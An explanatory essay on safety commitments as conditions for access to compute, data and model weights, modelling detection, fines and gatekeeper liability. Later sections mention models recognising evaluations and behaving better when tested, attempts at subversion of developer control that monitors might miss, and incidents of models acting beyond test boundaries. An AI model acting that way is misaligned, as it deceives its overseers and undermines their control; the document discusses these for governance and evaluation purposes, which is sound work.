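# Safety commitments as a condition of access to compute, data and model weights

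## What an access condition is

An access condition is a term that someone must accept and continue to meet in order to get or keep a resource that another party controls. In artificial intelligence, the resource is usually computing power, data or a trained model, and the term is often a promise about safety. In June 2026, for example, the US government put export controls on the two newest models of Anthropic, a US AI company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then switched both off for every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter withdrawing the controls that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks in the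 models, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity.

A gatekeeper is anyone who controls a resource and can grant, refuse or withdraw access to it. In Anthropic's case, the gatekeeper was a licensing agency. A cloud firm, a hospital's data committee or an AI company can also be one, and Anthropic is itself a gatekeeper for everyone who builds on its models.

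### Compute, data and model weights

Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A developer with that money still needs several things from other people.

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. People count it in chips or in arithmetic operations, and often use the word for the hardware itself. The main stage of training a large model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million, nearly all of it rented from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that serves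 as a common unit. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips, so a condition imposed by an outside cloud firm would matter much less to them. OpenAI and Anthropic may also become somewhat less reliant on rented chips, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both reportedly want to own some of their hardware.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose count does not capture every chip owner. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces. A government with authority over one of these companies can decide which countries that company's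 products reach.

Data is the material a model learns from. Developers of language models collect much of it from the open internet, where they don't have to apply for access. Developers of medical or biological models may need scarcer data, such as patient records or genomes, and the hospital or biobank that holds it can set conditions for access.

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and model weights are the learned numbers that set the strength of each connection. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Most firms cannot afford to train a leading model, so they build on one that another company has trained, and that company decides how they can access it. It may publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and offer an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive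 answers. Some APIs also let the customer fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further for a particular purpose, without receiving the weights.

A chip is much easier to withhold than a file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that a chip has finite throughput, so nobody else can use the capacity one person is using, and that its owner can always disconnect it from the network. Copying a dataset or a set of weights costs almost nothing, and deleting the original does not affect the copies. Laws help restrict access to files, but imperfectly, especially across borders. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The paper therefore rates compute "high" on how easily an owner can exclude others, and data and trained models only "medium".

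### Training a model and running it

Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm repeatedly measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Inference is the use of the model after training. When someone asks it to plan a trip, for example, it computes an answer from weights that are already fixed.

One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, so running the model (inference) also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. Models that reason at length before they reply need even more compute for inference.

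The difference affects what a gatekeeper can control. Training at the frontier has generally needed thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of power, which is hard to hide. Running a single copy of the finished model takes relatively little hardware, and Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to detect which computers were doing it. So a cloud firm has strong leverage over a developer that is training a large model, and still has leverage over one that must serve millions of customers every day. It has much less over a developer that wants only to run a few copies for itself or to release the weights online.

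### Four steps, from screening to sanction

Access arrangements differ greatly in their details, but all have the same four steps. The gatekeeper screens the applicant, the applicant accepts terms, the gatekeeper monitors what happens next, and it applies a sanction if the recipient breaks the terms.

A start-up might want to rent 20,000 AI chips from a cloud firm for 90 days to train a language model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a cloud firm could see and do in such a case. Some of the checks it describes are ordinary practice and others are proposals.

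*Screening.* The cloud firm finds out who the start-up is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. This is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, like those banks carry out. The firm also checks whether the start-up is on government lists such as the US Commerce Department's Entity List. If the law requires the start-up to tell the government about its training run, the firm could also withhold the chips until it sees proof that the start-up has done so.

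Suppose a start-up signs a contract for access to chips. The contract bans it from using the chips for cyberattacks, requires it to notify the authorities before training a model with more than 10^25 operations, and includes a promise to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release.

*Monitoring.* The cloud firm has billing records and basic data on how hard its hardware is working. That is enough for a fair estimate of the size of the run, which is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the number of seconds. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, then over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds)

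20,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

The start-up has passed the limit in its contract, 10^25 operations, which is also the threshold above which the EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Heim and colleagues think the cloud firm could probably also tell from the pattern of hardware use whether a large job is training or inference. But unless it looks directly at the customer's code and data, it cannot see which data the start-up trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. The promise to test is therefore the one the cloud firm is least able to check. "Confidential computing", a set of techniques for proving facts about a computation without revealing its contents, might eventually change that. Even the count of operations can be evaded, since a customer could in principle divide the work among seven cloud firms, each of which would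 record less than 10^25.

As a *sanction*, the firm can slow the job, cut the number of chips, stop the job, charge a penalty, close the account or report the start-up to the authorities. Closing an account is easy and routine for cloud firms, but finding and disabling one model among a customer's workloads is harder because the firm again has to look inside them. The effect of closing an account also depends on timing. On day 30, it leaves the start-up with a half-trained model and the need to find another 20,000 chips, but by day 91 the start-up has already copied the finished weights elsewhere.

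### Use restrictions and conduct conditions

The imaginary contract contains different kinds of terms. The ban on cyberattacks is a use restriction, because it limits what the start-up may do with the rented chips. The promise to test every model before release is a conduct condition, which covers the start-up's behaviour in general, including models it trains on somebody else's hardware. The duty to notify falls between the two, since activity on the rented chips triggers it but the start-up fulfils it elsewhere.

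A use restriction covers what a gatekeeper can observe, because any breach happens on its own premises or with its own product. But the start-up can easily comply with the restriction and still defeat its purpose by doing the forbidden work on other chips. The terms of a conduct condition cover that work too, which brings it nearer to what people who worry about AI safety want, namely careful developers. To enforce it, though, the gatekeeper has to find out what the developer does elsewhere, and be willing to withdraw its chips over behaviour that didn't involve them. The commitments in Lutnick's letter were partly conduct conditions, since they extended to models that Anthropic had not yet built.

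### What a gatekeeper can take back

Revocable access is access that the gatekeeper can end at any time, as a cloud firm can by closing an account. A company cannot revoke access to model weights it has published. Websites can remove the files, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues state that there is no way to recall the copies people have already made. The table includes the secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where approved researchers analyse data that they cannot take away.

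| Resource | Can the gatekeeper end access later? | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, after sale | No | The chips, for their working life |
| Rented compute | Yes | Any model already trained and copied out |
| Data in a secure enclave | Yes | Results that the enclave's staff have let out |
| Downloaded data | No | A full copy |
| Downloaded weights | No | A full copy, which the recipient can modify |
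| API access | Yes | Answers already received |

The right-hand column is a reason not to rely too heavily on the middle one. After any kind of revocable access ends, the recipient keeps something, and sometimes that is most of what they wanted. The start-up rented chips to get a model, and it keeps the model. API answers can be valuable in the same way. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. The student keeps that ability even if the developer later loses access to the API.

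The entries marked "no" need some qualification too. A seller that has delivered a chip can still sue for breach of contract. It can also refuse to sell the next one, which is a real threat to a developer that needs new hardware every year or two. The strength of that threat depends on the developer's outside option, meaning what it can do if the gatekeeper refuses: go to another supplier or another country, use an open model, or go without. The entry for chips might also change if engineers build hardware that an authority could restrict remotely after sale, which is one of the ideas Sastry and colleagues discuss.

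### Why access appeals as a lever

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that even the EU's AI Act and the US executive order then in force lacked robust ways to verify compliance, and that governments often had to rely on what AI companies reported about themselves. A gatekeeper already has a relationship with the developer, holds some records about it, and can act without waiting for a court. Gatekeepers are also few, at least for compute. Governments have long used private firms as gatekeepers, such as airlines that check passengers' identities and banks that look for laundered money.

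According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compute is now the most prominent regulatory lever in both enacted laws and proposed international agreements, because large training runs can be detected, access to chips can be restricted and operations can be counted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud firms would confirm the notice before releasing the chips. This could grow into a licensing system in which developers must register to get large-scale compute. The board considers the scheme technically feasible but doesn't address the politics, which may well be harder. Critics of licensing fear that it would shut out competitors and concentrate power, and Heim and colleagues themselves warn that developers could move to countries with looser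 rules.

All of these schemes apply when a developer asks for access, but most of the behaviour that matters for safety comes later, when the developer trains, tests and releases its models. The central question about access conditions is whether they change what the developer does once it has access. The imaginary start-up might sign the contract and test its models because the contract requires it, test them as it would have done anyway, or not test them at all, and the signed contract would look the same in each case.

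## When a condition changes behaviour: value, detection and penalty

The start-up that rents 20,000 chips on condition that it tests its models makes two decisions. It decides whether to sign the contract, and later, when it has the chips, whether to do the testing. Each decision is a comparison of payoffs, and five quantities are enough to write them down:

- V is the value of access to the developer.
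- c is the cost of complying with the condition.
- O is the value of the developer's outside option, the best it can do without this gatekeeper.
- p is the chance that the gatekeeper catches a breach.
- F is the fine, or any other penalty on top of losing access.

### Signing and complying

A developer that means to keep its word gets V − c if it signs and O if it refuses, so it signs if

V − c ≥ O.

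Suppose the access is revocable, and the gatekeeper ends it on catching a breach. A developer that breaches the terms saves c. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and it gets the full V. With probability p it falls back on O and pays F. On average, a breach brings

(1 − p)V + p(O − F) = V − p(V − O + F).

Compliance brings V − c, so the developer complies if

c ≤ p(V − O + F).

The right-hand side is the expected loss from a breach. If the gatekeeper closes the account, the developer loses only V − O, because it can go elsewhere.

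Suppose access is worth V = 100 to the start-up, testing costs c = 20, and the start-up's best alternative without access is worth O = 60, say in millions of dollars. Complying brings it 80, which is more than 60, so it signs. If there is no fine, losing access costs it 40, and it will spend 20 on testing only if the cloud firm detects at least half of breaches (p = 0.5). With a fine of 160, a detected breach costs it 200, and detecting one in ten (p = 0.1) is enough.

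Suppose a rival offers almost equally good chips without conditions, so that O = 90. Compliance still brings 80, so the start-up goes to the rival. A less scrupulous developer might stay, because without a fine, signing and then cheating brings 100 − 10p, which is never less than 90. A condition without a fine can therefore drive away the developers that would have honoured it and keep the ones that won't. A fine of 160 with p = 0.1 removes this problem, since cheating then brings only 83, less than the 90 available from the rival.

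If the developer keeps the resource even when the gatekeeper catches it, as with downloaded weights, V and O drop out of the comparison. It complies only if

c ≤ pF.

With p = 0.1 and F = 40, the expected penalty is 4 and compliance costs 20, so the developer breaches. The fine would have to reach 200 to make compliance worthwhile. If access can be revoked, a fine of 160 is enough at the same p. The difference of 40 equals V − O, so the power to revoke access works like an additional fine of that size. It adds little deterrence when the developer has a good substitute.

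| Access | O | F | Lowest p that secures compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable | 60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Revocable | 60 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Revocable | 60 | 160 | 0.10 |
| Revocable | 75 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Revocable | 90 | any | None: an honest developer does not sign |
| Kept after a breach | 60 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Kept after a breach | 60 | 200 | 0.10 |

The threat of withdrawing access may stop working once training is over. A start-up that has to notify the authorities before training still needs the chips at that point, so a breach puts the whole of V − O at risk. The promise to test before release falls due after training, when the start-up may already have copied out its weights. If it has, only the fine deters a breach, unless the start-up wants more chips for its next model.

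### Detection and the size of the fine

This way of reasoning about rule-breaking comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offending as an ordinary economic choice. In Becker's account, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders have the same basic motives as other people but stand to gain and lose different things. On that view, a conscientious AI company might break its promise if testing would delay a launch by months, and a careless one might keep it if it would otherwise lose chips it could not replace.

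Becker also asked how much to spend on enforcement. Police, courts and equipment cost money, so the best policy minimises the total loss from offences, enforcement and punishment, and it leaves some offenders unpunished. The gatekeeper in the example has a similar choice. It can catch half of all breaches and levy no fine, or catch a tenth and levy a fine of 160. The second option seems better because inspectors are expensive and writing a large fine into a contract costs little.

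But a start-up with assets of 50 can't pay 160. The most it can lose from a detected breach is 40 in access and 50 in money, so p has to be at least 0.22, however large the fine in the contract. If it holds a copy of the weights, p has to be at least 0.4. There may be other reasons to prefer detection. Becker cites a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to a change in the punishment, and says that no prominent theory explained why. The inequalities above don't explain it either, since doubling p has the same effect as doubling the loss from a detected breach.

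*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies nearly the same inequality to companies under India's data-protection law. In its example, a company can spend 10 crore rupees a year on compliance (a crore is ten million) or risk a fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. If the probability of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes is 0.15, the expected loss is 52.5 crore, so the company complies. It would comply at any probability above about 0.029. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That conclusion depends on compliance being cheap. If compliance cost 100 crore, which is conceivable for a commitment that delays a product, the probability would have to exceed about 0.29.

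### Threats that the gatekeeper may not carry out

So far we have assumed that the gatekeeper ends access whenever it catches a breach. But a cloud firm that cuts off a customer loses rent until it finds another for the chips, and the old customer may sue. If the firm tolerates the breach, the authorities may penalise it and other customers may learn that it doesn't enforce its terms. A threat to cut off access is credible only if the gatekeeper would lose less by carrying it out than by tolerating the breach.

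Suppose it would cost the cloud firm 30 to cut off the start-up and 10 to do nothing. If the start-up knows this, it will expect to keep its chips. If it puts the chance of a cut-off at one in four, its expected loss from a detected breach falls from 40 to 10. That is less than the 20 it would spend on testing, so without a fine even perfect detection would not persuade it to test. If the start-up is sure the firm will do nothing, revocable access gives the firm no more power than it would have over a downloaded copy.

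A smaller sanction is sometimes more credible. Slowing a start-up's job for a week costs the cloud firm less than losing the customer, although it also costs the start-up less. A government can also change the gatekeeper's incentives. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) sets up a game among users, developers and regulators in which regulators bear a cost when they punish a developer, and the government rewards them for catching developers who break the rules. If the reward is smaller than the cost of punishment, a regulator that considers only its own payoff has no reason to act.

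For private gatekeepers, the corresponding instrument is usually liability. Suppose keeping a customer is worth 30 to a cloud firm, and the firm faces a penalty of 100 if the authorities find out that it tolerated the customer's breach. If they find out one time in ten, the expected penalty is 10 and the firm prefers to keep the customer. It would prefer to act only if they found out more than three times in ten. Weak public enforcement therefore also weakens the incentive of the gatekeepers who are supposed to make up for it, because authorities who rarely discover a developer's breach will rarely discover that a gatekeeper tolerated it.

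### Kraakman's conditions applied to AI

The standard work on such liability is by Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who defined it as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts is an example. The definition is narrower than the sense of "gatekeeper" used here, which includes government agencies and companies that set terms no law requires. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing the liability:

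- There is serious misconduct that workable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Fines are a weak penalty for a start-up whose model could do far more damage than the company could pay for. The case for access conditions is weaker for the largest developers, which a government can fine directly. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with the direct liability of individuals and companies, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Anyone proposing liability for cloud firms would have to show this, which depends on many conditions that are hard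 to establish.

*Weak private incentives.* Cloud firms want to keep out customers who don't pay or who attack their networks, but they have less reason to care whether a paying customer tests its models. Scholars have long debated how far markets solve this kind of problem. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* argues that contracts alone should often give certifiers, who vouch for other firms' products, enough incentive to screen accurately, though it accepts that markets may fail. *Intermediaries Revisited* checks that optimism against the record and finds repeated allegations of laxity, self-dealing and collusion even against established certifiers, as well as the credit rating agencies' failures in the 2008 financial crisis. Cloud firms probably have weaker incentives than certifiers, because their customers pay for chips, not for a trustworthy verdict.

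*Reliable prevention* is the hardest condition for AI to meet, because it requires both a credible threat and a poor outside option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that closing accounts doesn't stop customers who move to less regulated countries or run their own chips.

Zittrain's history includes a case in which gatekeeping failed for a similar reason. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost a copyright case in the US Supreme Court in 2005. The defeat had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software, because the newest networks often had no central service to shut down. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a comparable argument about AI, that highly capable open-weight models make control through compute partly obsolete because people can run them without going through a few cloud firms. The comparison works better for running models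 than for training frontier ones, which still takes thousands of chips.

*Ease of detection.* Kraakman, as summarised by Zittrain, distinguished several roles. A bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, a whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, and a chaperone monitors and influences a client over a long relationship. A cloud firm can act as a bouncer by checking a sanctions list, and as a whistleblower when its own records show a large training run that the customer hasn't reported. It would have to become a chaperone to find out whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues note that cloud firms don't look at customers' data without permission unless they must do so by law or to keep their systems running.

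Many conditions on conduct require someone to monitor the developer, which is harder for firms further removed from it in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the "accountability horizon", the idea that firms see little of the supply chain beyond their own contractual partners. A chip maker that sells to a cloud firm would thus know even less about a start-up using the cloud service than the cloud firm does. Violations are also harder to detect when a provider has many customers. *Beyond Training* observes that identity checks on training usually concern a few large customers with long jobs, while an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs.

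A contract can make detection easier. *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulators who require firms to reserve a right to inspect their business partners, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. A similar clause in a cloud contract would raise p, the probability of detection, because the cloud firm could ask to see test results that its own records don't contain. *The New Gatekeepers* also warns that a badly designed arrangement would create a large area of unaccountable authority.

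### Liability that discourages looking

Liability can also make gatekeepers look less closely. In 1991 a US court cleared the online service CompuServe over an allegedly defamatory newsletter, because it saw the company as a passive distributor with no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995 another court held that a competitor, Prodigy, had taken on the greater responsibility of a publisher. As Zittrain recounts, Prodigy, which had advertised itself as a family service, was exposed to liability because it screened its message boards. The court acknowledged that the company might prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the decision in 1996.

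A cloud firm under a similar rule would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its customers, so p would fall. Strict liability, which applies whatever the gatekeeper knew, removes that benefit, but Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that it would deter too much. A cloud firm liable for everything its customers did might refuse any start-up that looked risky, including honest ones. Kraakman had already counted such harm to innocent third parties against gatekeeping.

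Later authors disagree about how much to rely on liability. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) argues that a form of strict liability proposed for financial markets would not suit firms that check whether companies comply with AI rules. It would instead have these firms disclose their testing methods, obtain accreditation and meet standards of independence. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), which covers the outside experts companies hire to help them obey the law, puts more weight on liability. It argues that public enforcers should be more lenient with a company for using such experts only if the experts themselves face a meaningful threat of liability or, at minimum, transparency.

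Both therefore see some use in disclosure. If cloud firms published how often they found breaches and how often they then closed accounts, developers and regulators could also judge whether the threat of closure was credible.

Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, makes the more basic objection that Kraakman's approach treats people seeking access as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights. This objection matters most where detection means reading what people write. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring each query to a model affects users' privacy directly, in a way that monitoring a training run does not. An AI company could raise p by inspecting every request to its API, but much of the burden would fall on its users.

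### What the inequalities leave out

*Reputation.* A developer that breaks a promise may lose customers, staff or investors as well as access. As in the Indian example, this loss can be added to the fine. With p = 0.1 and F = 40, a developer that has downloaded the weights breaches its terms, but it would comply if exposure also caused a reputational loss of 160. This works only if the breach becomes public, so a gatekeeper removes the threat if it settles the dispute privately.

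*Honest error.* Becker later added that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people. Let e be the chance that the gatekeeper wrongly punishes a developer that complied. Compliance then also carries a risk, and the inequality becomes

c ≤ (p − e)(V − O + F).

With p = 0.1, e = 0.05 and a fine of 160, the right-hand side is 10, and the start-up no longer complies. A fine of 360 would bring the right-hand side back to 20, but the risk of a wrongful penalty would then cost an honest start-up 20 on average, which is all it stood to gain by signing. If e were any higher, no fine could persuade it both to sign and to comply, so a gatekeeper that can't reliably tell a breach from a mistake can't solve this by raising the fine.

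A cloud firm may know exactly what a customer did and still be unable to show that the customer broke a vague promise, such as one to do "adequate" testing. If the firm learns the facts in half of all cases and can prove a breach in a fifth of those, then p, the chance of proving a breach, is 0.1. Closer monitoring can help the firm learn the facts more often, but whether those facts prove a breach depends on how the contract defines the commitment.

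*Norms, and commitments that developers would have kept anyway.* Some engineers regard testing as part of their job and would object if a manager told them to skip it. Testing may also pay for itself by finding faults before customers do. In such a company c is zero or negative, and it tests its models even if p is zero.

Suppose five developers differ only in their testing costs of −5, 5, 15, 30 and 50. Each faces V = 100, O = 60, p = 0.1 and F = 160, so each complies if testing costs it no more than 20. All five sign, because even a developer that intends to cheat expects 80, which is more than O. Three of them test their models, but the one with a cost of −5 would have done so without the contract, so the condition has changed the behaviour of two of the five. The gatekeeper can't learn this by counting signatures or tests unless it knows what the developers would have done without the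 condition. If the gatekeeper raised p to 0.25, the developer with a cost of 30 would start testing, and the one with a cost of 50 would leave for another supplier.

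## Safety commitments that can be written down and checked

A gatekeeper that wants to prove breaches more often can start by writing contract terms that are easier to check. For example, if a developer promises to give an outside evaluator access to each new model at least 30 days before release, a cloud firm has a date to check, an evaluator's name and a document to request. But the terms that are easiest to check tend to reveal the least about whether a developer's models are safe. The table lists terms roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

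| What the gatekeeper requires | Evidence of compliance | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Company registration, ownership records | The gatekeeper |
| Compute used | Billing records, hardware data | The cloud firm, or an agency that pools several firms' records |
| Security of model weights | Access logs, results of staged break-ins | A security firm with access to internal systems |
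| A published safety framework | The document, and records of decisions made under it | Anyone for the document, an auditor for the records |
| Outside evaluation before release | A dated report that identifies the model version | The evaluator, who can confirm it to the gatekeeper |
| Incident reports | The reports, plus logs and staff interviews that might reveal missing ones | A regulator, or an evaluator inside the company |
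| A halt at a capability threshold | Test results, and compute records showing that training stopped | An evaluator and the cloud firm together |
| A model that is in fact aligned | None that would settle the question | Nobody yet |

The order isn't exact. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a safety framework exists, which is much quicker than testing how secure the model weights are. Checking whether the developer follows the framework takes longer.

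The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers several of these things verifiable now or soon, including the amount of compute, how a developer divides it between training and inference, and whether the developer follows its declared testing protocols. The possible methods it lists are human auditors, tamper-resistant software records, chips that attest to their own activity, and whistleblower protection. Experts disagree about whether hardware could verify such things between rival states. Some estimate that it would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Ordinary commercial contracts will probably rely on human inspectors for some time.

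### Where the wording matters

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a risk assessment process that "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". A developer cannot breach this wording, because it permits the assessment without requiring it. If a gatekeeper requires only a published framework, it could receive one made up of such sentences, so the contract has to specify what the framework must commit the developer to.

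Outside evaluation before release is more demanding, and it has precedents. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced testing agreements between the US government's institute and both Anthropic and OpenAI. A cloud firm could ask such a body to confirm that it had tested a given model, but tests can differ widely. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She also said that the software around a model, called a harness, can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests a model without its harness may therefore miss some of what it can do.

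Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version of a model come too late. It gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a condition triggered by release doesn't cover that period.

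If a developer reports no incidents for a year, the gatekeeper can't tell whether the year was safe or an accident went unreported. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Because the partners already knew, OpenAI could hardly have kept those incidents entirely to itself. A contract could therefore require the developer and its evaluator to report incidents separately.

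If a developer has committed to halt training at a capability threshold, a cloud firm can tell fairly easily whether a large training job has stopped on its own machines, but even people with extensive access may be unsure whether the model reached the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used private company data to examine Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

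Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by METR's main estimate, Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8 (the 95% confidence interval). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a contract required a halt once progress reached twice the old rate, neither side could use these figures to prove whether the duty to halt had begun. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so the contract would also have to specify whether progress from other causes counts.

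### Why nobody can certify an aligned model

A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend, including in situations they never tested and when nobody is monitoring it. Reading the model's goals from its weights would be one way to establish this, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for understanding models' inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to an outside party. Even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify.

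The alternative is to watch how the model behaves, but testing can only put an upper bound on its failure rate. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%, so a model that handled a billion requests a day could still fail 300,000 times a day. The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful because some models can recognise a test. Apollo lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons why final testing is insufficient. If a model behaves better when it detects an evaluation, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

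Evaluators therefore check narrower claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outsiders try to verify or falsify them, much as auditors do in other industries. In its work at OpenAI, Apollo is examining four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

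- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims depend on one another. A clean record from internal use means little unless the claim about detectability also holds, because the monitors could have missed an attempt at subversion. A failed attempt to elicit subversion shows only that skilled people could not do it in a certain time with certain tools. If an evaluator confirmed all four claims, a gatekeeper would have good reason to trust the model, but not proof that it was aligned.

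### Conditions that came with computing power

The best-known private agreement of this kind involves G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, which would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies backed the deal with a binding assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that covers security, know-your-customer checks and responsible AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. These damages correspond to the fine in the earlier model, which G42 would face in addition to losing access.

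G42 changed its behaviour to secure access to American technology. Its chief executive told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. This step was costly, and an inspector could verify it by looking in the data centre. But it concerned national security and has little bearing on how carefully G42 tests its models.

The evidence on safety is weaker. G42 published a frontier safety framework in February 2025, the deadline it had accepted when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its agreement with Microsoft may also have required a framework, but Microsoft didn't publish the full terms, so outsiders can't attribute the framework to the agreement.

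Public computing programmes seem a natural place to try conduct conditions, since they offer free or subsidised compute to people who often have few alternatives. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, the UK's AI Research Resource, the European Union's EuroHPC AI factories and the IndiaAI programme all allocate computing time by application. Their terms appear to deal mainly with who the applicant is, whether the project has merit, and what the applicant may do with the machines. Where an application includes questions about ethics or responsible AI, the applicant provides a statement. None of the four seems to require recipients in general to submit their models to outside evaluation, or to halt at a capability threshold. That is sensible, because most recipients train models far smaller than frontier models, and a heavy testing duty could burden them more than the risk warrants.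 As a result, these programmes offer little evidence about whether such duties work.

The clearest recent example of conduct conditions is the set of commitments Anthropic made to the US government in June 2026 to have export controls lifted.

### Promises with no access attached

Developers have made many similar promises in return for nothing but goodwill. In 2023 a group of AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

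A zero means that the company had published nothing that earned a point. It may still have guarded its weights, since companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences. OpenAI (2025) did publish its own account of how it had met its voluntary commitments, citing its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which guides the release of its most advanced models. Such an account helps outsiders know what to ask about, but a gatekeeper that relied on it would be trusting the developer's own claims.

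The Seoul commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies initially promised to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Companies kept the promise to publish fairly well. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Some published late, but anyone could see which companies had published, which probably helped compliance.

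A promise to stop training is harder to keep. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone. As rivals caught up, complying would have put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage. The company could also rewrite the policy because it had written it, and no one outside had the power to hold it to the promise.

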